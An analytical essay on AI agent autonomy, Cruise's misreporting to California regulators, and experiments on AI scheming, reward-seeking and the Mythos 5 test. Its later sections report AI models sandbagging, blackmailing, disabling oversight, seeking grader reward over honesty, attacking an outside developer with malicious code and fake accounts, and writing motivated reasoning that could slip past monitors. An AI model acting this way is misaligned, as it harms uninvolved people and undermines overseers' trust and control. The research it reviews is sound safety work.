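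A third possible meaning is that no person can intervene in the system's work. A refund agent might fit this description even if it writes no code and chooses no goals.

### Influence from the bottom of the scale

Mitchell and colleagues want to limit what AI systems do without a human decision, and that is possible however much the systems influence people. For example, the model that drafts replies for the shop affects both the clerk and the customer, but it can't pay anyone. So the proposal isn't futile, even if we accept the argument from interaction and conclude that an AI system will always have agency.

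The argument does expose a gap in their scale. Suppose the shop sends the model's replies straight to customers, and one reply wrongly tells the woman with the broken kettle that she isn't entitled to a refund. She believes it and loses $40, even though the model controlled no part of the program. If the shop had trained the model by rewarding it when customers dropped their claims, the model might also be steering her by choosing whatever wording makes people give up. The scale would still class it as a simple processor. It would class the companion chatbot Day the same way, since Day's developers fixed the order in which its two models ran.

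Mitchell and colleagues partly recognise this. They write that even systems at the lowest level can produce humanlike text, which can lead to over-reliance and emotional entanglement. They cite a news report about a lawsuit alleging that a chatbot hinted to a child that he should kill his parents. But in their detailed table of risks, the danger listed for a humanlike simple processor is that it "may appear mechanical or scripted", and manipulation of trust appears only at the top level. The experiment in which a chatbot with a hidden goal talked people into harmful choices contradicts this part of the table, because that chatbot only produced text.

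Mitchell and colleagues draw a lesson about giving up control to machines from a false alarm in 1980. Computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. The example supports that lesson poorly, because in their account the computers only displayed false information, and people reacted to it. A second source of information helped people catch the error. Requiring a person's approval gives much less protection if the system that proposes an action is also the approver's only source of information about it.

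### Scales based on the user's role and on several dimensions

Engineers sorted automation into levels long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. For AI agents, the framework adopts five levels that Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025).

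Feng and colleagues name each level after the user's role. If the user is the shop's clerk, the roles could look like this:

- **Operator:** The clerk handles the complaint and asks the agent to look up the returns policy.
- **Collaborator:** The clerk and the agent divide the work, and the clerk can take over at any time.
- **Consultant:** The agent leads and asks for the clerk's preferences, such as whether to offer a voucher.
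- **Approver:** The clerk only removes obstacles and signs off on important steps, such as refunds above $100.
- **Observer:** The clerk can read a log and switch the agent off, but can't correct it.

Ranking agents by the user's role can give very different results from Mitchell and colleagues' scale. A coding agent that asks permission before every command is at the top of their scale but near the bottom of this one. An unsupervised refund agent with three fixed functions is below the top of their scale but at the observer level on this one. The shop has more reason to worry about the refund agent, so the user's role seems the better guide in this case.

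It is not a complete guide, though. Feng and colleagues warn that approvers may stop paying attention, and that a misaligned agent might gradually persuade them to accept risky actions. They also point out that an agent that can earn money after one easy approval is about as risky as one that needs no approval. They define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which may be another AI agent, so a low level of autonomy doesn't guarantee human control. In the refund case, the user might be the customer, whose approval of her own refund would not protect the shop.

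Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue *autonomy certificates*, stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. If the developer added a tool, the agent would need a new certificate. To find an agent's level, testers would first run it without help, then increase the user's involvement until the agent succeeded often enough.

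This test could give an incompetent agent the same rating as a restrained one. For example, an agent might pay refunds without asking and get a third of them wrong. It would fail when working alone, so the testers would add approvals until it passed and then rate it below the observer level. But nothing in its design would make it wait for approval when no one was there to give it. A better test would check whether the agent stops before a consequential action when the user is absent.

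A chatbot that only answers messages would be near the bottom of this scale too, because the user starts every exchange. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* avoids this problem by rating autonomy separately from *efficacy*, a system's ability to affect its environment. The other two dimensions are the complexity of a system's goals and the range of tasks it can do. On scales from 0 to 5, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the Go-playing program AlphaGo 3 for autonomy but only 1 for efficacy, because its moves affect nothing outside the game. ChatGPT-3.5 scores lower than AlphaGo on autonomy, with a 2, but higher on efficacy, also with a 2, because it can influence what people think and decide.

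Even these ratings may rate persuasion too low. For the same degree of impact, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate a system one point lower if it acts through people rather than on physical objects. The lower rating makes sense when a doctor can check a suggested diagnosis against her own examination, but less so when the system weakens the judgement people would use to check its output.

Efficacy also measures influence rather than steering. A chatbot trained to make customers give up their claims could get the same rating as one that is mistaken about the refund policy. A regulator would need the causal test to tell them apart.

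### Tool AI and the competition argument

Long before today's agents, people were debating whether AI should act or only advise. In his 2012 essay *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed building "tool AI" modeled on Google Maps. He described an agent as a system that calculates which action would best achieve a goal and then carries it out. A tool does the same calculation but displays the result, and the user decides what to do. If the calculation is a separate step in the program, programmers can choose whether the program acts on the answer or only shows it.

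The mapping software in Karnofsky's example influences drivers without steering them. It normally ranks routes by travel time, not by how drivers will react to seeing them, so it would show the same route to a driver who always ignored it. But separating calculation from action does not rule out steering, because a tool could still choose what to display according to how people would respond.

The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in 2016, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that tools would lose to agents in competition. Waiting for human approval takes time and costs money. A trading program that needs permission for every order, for example, will often be too late. Gwern also argued that agents would be better at thinking, because choosing what to look up, which experiment to run or how long to keep calculating is a kind of action. If he is right, tool AI can be built, but the companies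 that rely on it will fall behind. Critics make a similar objection to LawZero's Scientist AI.

Eric Drexler suggested an intermediate design in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He imagined many AI services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. Together they could do anything a general-purpose agent could, including AI research, without any single system pursuing long-term goals of its own. In the shop, one service might classify the complaint, another check the policy and a third make the payment.

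This partly answers Gwern, because a service can act quickly without asking permission for each step. But it makes the combination of services harder to check. In the experiment with the sepsis program, dividing the work among AI agents meant that too little attention went to whether the whole program was safe. A set of bounded services could have the same weakness.

### How autonomous agents are now

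Gwern's prediction that useful AI would be agents has largely come true. The nonprofit METR measures AI abilities by a *time horizon*, the time humans typically take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). On METR's original chart, this horizon doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models were still improving quickly at work relevant to AI research. Long tasks usually require running programs, reading the results and trying again, which a system that only displays an answer cannot do.

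A time horizon measures a system's ability, not how much freedom people give it. It is also a poor guide to performance on tasks with no clear right answer. Newsroom America reports that METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than time-horizon tests imply. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time in the company's own work grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted.

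Gwern also expected competition to push people out of the decisions, which has so far happened only in part. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI has automated some parts of AI research but that humans remain involved. The Russian-language article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) reports that AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed human work. People also reviewed every change before release, chose research directions and diagnosed problems in training.

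The share of code changes that staff delegated entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September, an increase of more than half in five months. If it kept growing at that rate, agents would handle most changes by early 2028. Two measurements are a weak basis for a forecast, but they suggest that the current division of work between staff and agents may not last.

Evidence from Anthropic suggests that a company can gain a lot from AI while people still direct the work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. Staff told METR that they mainly used the models as assistants, but there were signs that fully autonomous contributions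 would soon play a larger part. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

If METR's estimate is about right, companies have a strong competitive reason to use AI agents but do not yet have to leave them unsupervised to keep up. The pressure to do so could grow once human decisions become the slowest part of the work. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said in November that AI's help in building new models had sped up the lab's progress, but that human oversight would remain essential, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026).

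Distrust also slows the move to autonomy. By May 2026, a Claude model had completed some tasks that take skilled people about 16 hours. That month, fasterplease argued in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* that such a record would not by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. For example, a shop that has to pay for wrong refunds has a commercial reason to keep its clerk.

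### Defenders of greater autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues discuss some people's hope that full autonomy could help scientists understand human intelligence, compensate for human irrationality or, in a system with very general abilities, help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. They reply that people should keep some control over even the most capable AI. They also say they found no clear benefit of full autonomy, but their own table lists one, the complete automation of complex processes. It would be more accurate to say they think the risks outweigh the benefits.

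Feng and colleagues generally expect the same of observer-level agents but describe two possible exceptions. One is an agent in a closed environment, such as a simulation, where its mistakes can't affect the outside world. The other is an agent whose task is so complex that human intervention makes the result worse. Developers can test for the second by comparing results with and without a user. If the shop's clerks blocked more correct refunds than wrong ones, customers might do better without them. But a small trial could miss the rare, very expensive mistake that the clerks are there to stop. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel set a stricter condition. They consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system's effects are wholly contained, it is reliably aligned and its abilities are significantly limited.

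The philosopher Erich Riesen has made a moral case for fully autonomous weapons that can reliably follow the laws of war. Adewumi and colleagues object that he does not explain whose laws these would be or how anyone could verify the weapons' reliability. Verification seems the more serious problem, because his argument can't justify using a particular weapon until someone has shown that it can reliably follow those laws.

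Adewumi and colleagues also say their opposition to full autonomy should have no time limit. One of their reasons is that AI learns prejudice and deception from human data, and people have never got rid of these faults. But human supervisors have the same faults, so supervision may improve decisions in some tasks and not in others, and this may change as AI systems improve. A permanent rule needs a further reason, such as the value of being able to stop a system whose goal turns out to be a mistake, even if it pursues that goal more reliably than a person would.

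## Driverless cars in California and who answers for them

California controls how much a driverless car may do by giving permits to the company behind it, and it can take them back. In 2023 it took back permits from Cruise, General Motors' self-driving taxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Cruise had to answer for the car's driving. Some social scientists think that answering to others is part of agency. If they are right, the car had very little agency, even though it was driving itself.

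### The permits and the crash

A driverless taxi company needs permission from two state bodies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether its cars may use the roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may carry paying passengers. Cruise received its permissions in stages (California DMV, 2021). It could test cars with a safety driver from 2015 and without one from October 2020. In September 2021 it received a permit for commercial service on some San Francisco streets, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour. To get this permit, Cruise had to certify that its cars could follow traffic law, that it had judged them safe based on its own tests, and that it had $5 million in insurance or a bond.

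The CPUC then gave Cruise the state's first deployment permit for driverless passenger service. The permit let Cruise charge fares, but it covered only 30 cars, again at night. On 10 August 2023 the commission let Cruise charge for driverless rides at any hour. In the announcement by CPUC (2023), Commissioner John Reynolds said he believed the technology could make roads safer, but that the commission did not yet have the data to compare it with human drivers.

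Less than eight weeks later, on the evening of 2 October, an unknown driver hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a Cruise car. According to California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the car braked hard, ran over the pedestrian and stopped. It then began to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, and travelled about 20 feet, reaching 7 miles per hour, before it stopped again.

The next day, Cruise representatives showed the DMV a video that ended at the first stop, and did not mention that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government body and received the full video on 13 October. According to CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), a Cruise employee told a CPUC analyst by telephone that the car had stopped immediately and contacted remote assistance (staff who help the cars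 from a distance), but did not mention the pullover. The commission received the full video on 19 October. Cruise later wrote on its blog that it had "proactively" shared information with regulators, including the full video. The commission called this misleading.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing. It found that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date for the suspension, because Cruise had to satisfy the department that it had met the conditions for getting the permits back. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver.

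In 2024 Cruise settled with the CPUC for $112,500. Claims Journal (2024) describes this as the maximum penalty, $7,500 for each of the 15 days Cruise had withheld information. *California regulator to hold hearing on GM self-driving unit Cruise* (Lincoln Daily News) reports that the company had earlier offered $75,000 and had fired nine executives over the crash.

Only people could have committed the misrepresentation, since the car had no dealings with the DMV. The CPUC also penalized Cruise for withholding information, not for the injury. So Cruise's permission to operate depended both on how its cars drove and on whether its staff reported that driving honestly.

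### Who receives a notice now

Police normally give a traffic ticket to the driver, but a driverless car doesn't have one. Since 1 July 2026, California police have been able to issue a *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance* to the manufacturer when they see such a car break a traffic rule. The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains the procedure. The officer, who may first tell a remote operator that a notice is coming, leaves it in the car with the registration and insurance papers or gives it to a company representative at the scene. The manufacturer has 72 hours to send it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer marked the driving as dangerous. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* quotes the reasoning for issuing the notice to the manufacturer: "the manufacturer is the entity responsible for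 correcting the behavior".

The section on these notices in California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lets the DMV demand sensor data and video from the manufacturer, but sets no fine. If the DMV finds a problem, it can reduce the company's fleet, area or hours, or require a person in the car. It can still suspend a permit immediately if the cars pose an imminent hazard or the manufacturer misrepresents safety information.

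These rules would not automatically reveal an omission like Cruise's. Each car's crash recorder has to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, but Cruise left out what its car did afterwards. The DMV would still have to know to ask for the later footage.

The rules also require a personal permit for a *remote driver*, who can do some or all of the driving from a distance. They don't require one for a *remote assistant*, who only gives guidance while the car keeps continuous control. The California DMV had planned to require permits for assistants too, but dropped the idea after comments that assistants don't do the driving, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*.

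### Flexibility and accountability

Timaite and Castelle adopt Enfield and Kockelman's account of agency from linguistic anthropology, which has two dimensions. *Flexibility* is the capacity to determine behaviour and its outcomes. *Accountability* concerns how other people interpret and respond to that behaviour. Each has three elements, which the table applies to driverless taxis.

| Element | The car | The company | Remote staff |
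|---|---|---|---|
| **Control:** determining whether a behaviour occurs | Brakes and pulls over with nobody at the wheel | Supplies the software and can halt the fleet | Remote drivers can drive; assistants can only guide |
| **Composition:** designing behaviour to achieve something | Works out a path to the roadside | Decides when cars should pull over | Can suggest a way around an obstacle |
| **Anticipation:** foreseeing how others will react | May predict whether another driver will give way | Can foresee how regulators will react to a report | Can foresee how a police officer will react |
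| **Evaluation:** receiving praise or blame, and giving reasons on demand | People can criticise its driving, but it supplies only data | Has to explain crashes to regulators | Can explain the advice they gave |
| **Entitlement:** having a right to act | None of its own | Holds the permits | Remote drivers hold personal permits |
| **Obligation:** having a duty to act | None of its own | Must report crashes and pass on notices | Must be reachable by emergency crews within 30 seconds |

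The car has a good deal of flexibility and almost no accountability, though even its flexibility is uncertain in the case of the pullover. Getting out of traffic is usually sensible, and California asks manufacturers to describe how a car will do it after a system failure. A car whose goal was to avoid injury would have stayed where it was if it could detect the pedestrian. We can't tell from a single crash whether the car failed to detect the pedestrian or just followed a fixed routine. The DMV concluded only that Cruise's cars "may lack the ability" to respond safely in such incidents.

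Giving reasons makes somebody accountable only if other people can do something about bad ones, so a car would not become accountable just because it could talk. A manufacturer could add a language model that answered "Why did you pull over?" in fluent sentences. But if the answer was unsatisfactory, the DMV would still have to restrict the manufacturer's permit, because no penalty would matter to the car.

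Accountability is less clearly divided when people own the car. Timaite and Castelle compare a person walking, a person driving an ordinary car, and a person behind the wheel of a self-driving car that a company designed. In the last case, people dispute who should answer for an accident. Some cars that California classes as autonomous need a person in the driver's seat ready to take over, and the manufacturer must give owners a document setting out their responsibilities and the company's. The document could clarify who is responsible, but a company could also use it to shift blame to its customers.

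### Agency as something society grants

Anicker and colleagues, sociologists who study when people treat AI systems as agents, call this process the *social licensing* of agency. A society treats only some things as agents that it can hold accountable for their actions. Timaite and Castelle think this idea could ground regulation of AI agents in evidence about how people assign agency.

California's permits are literal licences, though the state gives them to the company and not to the car. After the suspension, Cruise's cars could presumably drive just as before, but the company was no longer allowed to run them without a safety driver. If agency is a social licence, regulators can remove it without changing anything inside the machine.

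The idea of a licence explains permission well but doesn't explain danger, because a man who drives after losing his licence can still hit somebody. Enfield and Kockelman's scheme deals with danger better than the idea of a licence alone, because it counts flexibility separately. The suspension took away Cruise's entitlement to operate driverless cars but didn't change what the cars could do.

Timaite and Castelle apply the scheme to the six definitions of an AI agent from the 1990s. All six include control and composition. Only Castelfranchi's includes anticipation or any form of accountability, namely an obligation such as returning a favour to another agent. None includes evaluation or entitlement. Pattie Maes, for example, defined an agent in 1993 as a system that tries to fulfil a set of goals in a complex, changing environment. The Cruise car fits her definition, but nobody could hold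 it to account. Current AI agents largely lack agency by the scheme's standard, as the title *Agents without Agency* implies.

An engineer who wants to know whether a program will keep pursuing a goal when conditions change has a good reason to leave blame to somebody else. So the grid doesn't show that the other researchers were wrong to leave accountability out.

Timaite and Castelle's relational view implies that AI agency can be avoided, even though every system has some relation to its users. The argument from interaction would count the Cruise car as an agent because it directly affected the pedestrian, but if agency requires accountability, the car wasn't one. A society could then avoid creating artificial agents by always holding people and companies accountable instead of machines, however much the machines could do. This would not by itself have protected the pedestrian.

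Holding companies responsible might protect people indirectly, by giving the companies a reason to build safer products. This is why Timaite and Castelle worry that calling products agents will shift blame away from the companies that make them. They cite the sociologist Monica Casper, who argued in 1994 that attributing agency to non-humans can deflect attention from human power and accountability. Cruise would have had trouble blaming its car, because the company held the permits and was legally responsible for reporting. A company that sells AI agents for office work often has no comparable permit to lose, so the warning is more relevant to that kind of company.

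### Whether denying agency hides a loss of control

Chan and colleagues discuss critics who call AI agency a myth that hides the people responsible. They share the critics' concern about blame but reach the opposite conclusion, arguing that if we think AI systems cannot possibly have agency, we will fail to recognise when we are giving up our own agency to them. They also want to counter the belief that developers fully control what their systems do.

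Chan and colleagues don't think that recognising a system's agency excuses anybody. An employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, although the employee is clearly an agent. Similarly, a company can be responsible for a system whose individual actions it did not choose. They add that holding individuals accountable isn't enough, because economic incentives and company culture also shape what developers do. Firing nine executives, for instance, would not necessarily change the pressures on their replacements.

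Timaite and Castelle criticise Chan and colleagues for writing about "increasing agency" without defining agency directly. Cruise's history suggests that something was increasing, whatever we call it. In 2015 a person sat in each test car and could take over. By August 2023 the company could carry paying passengers at any hour with no driver. A safety driver might have kept the car still after the first stop. The DMV seems to have recognised the difference a safety driver makes, since it suspended driverless operation but kept the permit for testing with one.

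However, the DMV kept track of this transfer of control without calling the cars agents. Its rules distinguish between driving by the car, by a person in the driver's seat and by a remote driver, and they make the manufacturer responsible for the car's compliance. So the warning from Chan and colleagues applies mainly to people who deny that a system has agency and then stop asking what it controls. Timaite and Castelle can avoid this mistake because their grid includes control as an element.

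The decision about remote assistants is a mild example of what worries Timaite and Castelle. The DMV dropped personal permits for assistants partly because the car keeps control of the driving. That description may be accurate, and manufacturers must still train assistants and keep records of their driving licences. But an assistant's bad advice could contribute to a crash, and attributing control to the car has already reduced the state's direct oversight of assistants.

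## Whether experiments on AI agents assume the agency they report

Much of the evidence that AI agents deceive people or pursue goals of their own comes from staged experiments, and researchers can unintentionally build the goal into the situation they stage. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) made this objection to research on *scheming*, which means covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, and they want better experiments because they take the risk seriously.

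"Lessons from a Chimp" compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped to teach a chimpanzee called Nim to sign in sentences. Other researchers had reported impressive examples, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. But when Terrace recorded every session and counted the signs, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the signs they hoped to see. Experiments on language models have a similar problem, because a model responds to text it is given, and that text may hint at the behaviour the researcher is looking for.

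### An experiment on deliberate underperformance

In one experiment that Summerfield and colleagues discuss, researchers told a model that its goal was to advance human progress through research in mathematics. When they also told it that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half the questions correctly, it did worse, and its written reasoning mentioned the need to underperform. Researchers call this *sandbagging*, or hiding an ability for strategic reasons.

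A less alarming explanation is that the model acted on the goal the researchers gave it, after they told it that good answers would get in the way. In a related experiment, they told a model to "achieve YOUR goal at all costs" and then let it discover that its developers wanted something else. If the model disables an oversight mechanism, it might be scheming or following its instructions. Summerfield and colleagues object that such studies don't show which, because they have no stated theory of how a model chooses between conflicting goals. They suggest trying the same conflict with a harmless story, such as telling a model to recommend one dessert while also telling it that another is better. If the model wavers between desserts as often as it wavers over shutting itself down, its wavering over shutdown is poor evidence of a drive to survive.

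Despite this criticism, the sandbagging experiment is some evidence that the model could steer towards a goal it had been given. The model's answers changed when the experiment changed what good answers would lead to, which meets the causal criterion. This is not evidence that the model would care about being deployed if nobody had given it the goal. The study that introduced the term "sandbagging" is weaker, because its models were told to get dangerous questions wrong and did so, which shows that they follow instructions.

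Summerfield and colleagues also compare a model to an actor, whose willingness to play a gangster is weak evidence of how he behaves offstage. This comparison understates the danger of AI agents because a model that plays a blackmailer while connected to a company's email can send a real threat, unlike an actor on stage. Users also often give agents goals, so the means an agent chooses matter even if none of its goals are its own. The criticism is stronger when it concerns how often agents would behave this way. In one experiment, a model blackmailed an employee after reading about his affair, but the researchers acknowledged that their scenario had ruled out other ways of reaching the goal, so a high rate of blackmail there is weak evidence of the rate in an ordinary office.

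Summerfield and colleagues also criticize researchers who read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers, as showing that models "understand that they are scheming". They say it is disputed whether the text reflects the process that produces the answer. And they object to describing a model as "pretending", since it can take on many roles and may have no identity of its own underneath them.

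Timaite and Castelle's relational view leads to a broader objection. If agency is something one party ascribes to another, a researcher who reads a transcript and reports scheming is ascribing it to the model rather than discovering it there. The percentage of "scheming" runs would then measure only how often researchers judged a model to be scheming. But researchers can instead count acts, such as how often a model switches off a monitor, and people who disagree about whether the model is an agent can still agree on the count.

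### Teaching a model opposite beliefs about its grader

OpenAI trained its reasoning model o3 partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic *grader* scores the model's outputs. A model trained this way may learn to do what its developers intend, or whatever it predicts the grader will score highly. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, nobody can tell from the model's behavior which of the two it has learned.

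In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for reward-seeking by changing what models believed about the preferences of their grader and of OpenAI's leadership. They used saved versions of o3 from early and late in a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In some, the grader rewarded finishing the task, and in others, OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. They then gave both copies coding tasks that could be completed only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

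The late version broke its promise in 87% of runs if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and in 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Højmark and colleagues measure the effect by subtracting one rate from the other:

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $f$ is a behaviour, in this case breaking the promise. The first term is how often the model breaks the promise when the grader $G$ favours doing so and the developer $D$ opposes it, and the second is how often it does so when their preferences are reversed. The result is 0.78 for the late version and 0.16 for the early one. A model that followed its developer's preference would have a negative score, and one whose behaviour depended on neither preference would score about zero.

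The researchers had good reason to give the grader and users opposite preferences. In early trials, they changed only one party's preference, and the models drew conclusions about what the others wanted. One model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from invented documents that EU law required a certain style of code. It reasoned that the leadership must support EU law and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that learns only that the grader likes something may conclude that users like it and do it for the users' sake. It can't draw that conclusion if the documents also give users the opposite preference.

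This tests for steering because it changes the consequences the model expects its output to have. Changing the real grader would not work, because a model that had finished training would never learn of the change. Højmark and colleagues instilled the beliefs through training because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in its prompt as a test, or not believe it.

The design avoids most of the faults that Summerfield and colleagues describe. Nobody told the model to seek reward. The documents described what each party prefers but not how AI models respond, so they gave the model no behaviour to copy. Many of the tests involved trivial choices, such as single or double quotation marks, where no sinister story could have prompted the result. The researchers checked the method on three other models, each trained to please a known party. On short programming tasks, the method identified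 the right party each time. In o3, preference for the grader tended to rise over the training run. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership instead, the gap between the two parties changed comparatively little, so the later versions of o3 had not just become more suggestible.

The results do not depend on the chain of thought either. The o3 versions wrote about their graders in 30–32% of transcripts from tests designed to detect reward-seeking, but their final actions were aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Someone who relied on the chain of thought would probably have missed some of this behaviour.

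Even so, the experiment doesn't establish what kind of steering produced the gap. A model that had learned to defer to graders as authorities would show the same gap as one that chose each output for its expected score. Researchers could try to separate these explanations by teaching a model that no grader would ever see a particular piece of work. Both sets of documents also made the early version break fewer promises than before, probably because they mentioned honesty so often, so neither rate means much without the other. Because these versions of o3 had no safety training, the figures may not hold for the model that OpenAI released.

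### Replays of the Mythos 5 incident

In July 2026, UK AISI asked several models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network, and the test produced misconduct that nobody had written into the scenario. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI deliberately left internet access on and that Anthropic's usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. AISI found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into an unrelated developer's software project and used fake accounts to press for approval. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

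AISI gave Mythos 5 its goal but did not suggest attacking an outsider, though the setting may have encouraged it. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), errors in some of the challenges put the intended solution off limits, much as the blackmail experiment closed off other ways of reaching the goal. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes AISI as admitting that its own design choices enabled the behaviour "to some degree".

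During the run, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated. In August, AISI was not yet sure how far the agent had believed this, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues made this easier to study by replaying the incident with different information. When an agent's text grows too long, software replaces it with a summary of the work so far, and the agent continues from that. They took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added statements that the developer was a real person, that he was unconnected to the test, or that the agent was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue, with another model inventing the responses to its actions, or asked it whether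 an attack would do harm.

With about four of the additions, Mythos 5 began to answer, more often than not, that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

That last figure is alarming for anyone who relies on instructions to control an agent, but Mythos 5 did stop in the other 22 runs. The order in the extra section was much more effective than the reasons not to attack in the 16 additions. In terms of the causal criterion, its conduct responded to a prohibition but not to whether a real person would suffer. It probably didn't just miss the information, because its answers to direct questions show that it could draw the right conclusion from the same summary. The gap between what it said and what it did is therefore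 evidence that avoiding harm to the developer had little influence on its actions, but not that it wanted to harm him.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over well to direct questions but badly to long, difficult tasks. They lacked the information about the training needed to test this. They also did not know whether it mattered when the model received the information. XenoSpectrum reports that recognising harm early reduced attacks, but that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. The AISI replays started when the attack was under way, so the same information might have had more effect if the model had received it earlier.

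The starting point matters even more when comparing Mythos 5 with other models. Five of the six other models in the replays, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, also frequently attacked in situations where they wrote that doing so would harm real people. But they were continuing from a summary of Mythos 5's work, which presented a half-finished attack as their own. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 new simulated challenges, in which the summary described only failed attempts at the assigned task. Mythos 5 then tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, but Opus 5 did so in 1% and GPT-5.5 in none. The replays seem to have prompted Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 to attack, much as Nim's trainers prompted him. They show that a model may continue an attack described in its notes, but not that it would start one.

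GPT-5.5's zero is not entirely reassuring either, because the main reason in its chain of thought for holding back was a practical obstacle. Opus 5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task.

### Biased reasoning and biased evidence

Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it favoured conclusions that would let it continue. For example, it inferred that the developer was an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant. This was a bad argument, since many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model they tested, including less capable ones from the same company.

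The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it looks. The developer was real, so a model that was wrong about this could only conclude that he was simulated, and poor arguments for the true conclusion are harder to spot. Models that have spent much of their training in simulations might also expect to be in one, whether or not that helps with the task. A better test would include replays in which the developer was simulated, and others in which attacking him would not help. A motivated bias should shrink in the second kind. There is already some evidence of motivated bias, since Mythos 5 became more likely to say that the developer was simulated as it got further into the task, although the evidence did not support this.

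A one-sided chain of thought is a practical problem for people who monitor AI agents by reading their reasoning. Anthropic said publicly that its internal systems would have flagged the conduct in AISI's test immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. But Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of a similar incident of its own, which found that one of its monitors would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's reasoning made it look acceptable. A monitor that treats such reasoning as an honest report makes the mistake that Summerfield and colleagues warned researchers about.

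Anthropic also ran replays. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs from one point in the transcript, compared with 0–13% for three other models. This agrees with AISI's finding that Mythos 5 was unusually prone to this behaviour. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have helped newer Claude models behave well, while AISI cannot rule out that they did so because they recognised a test.

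### When a model recognises a test

A test can exaggerate the danger if a model classifies its surroundings as simulated and attacks because it predicts that nobody will get hurt. The test can also understate the danger if the model classifies the situation as an alignment test and behaves better than usual.

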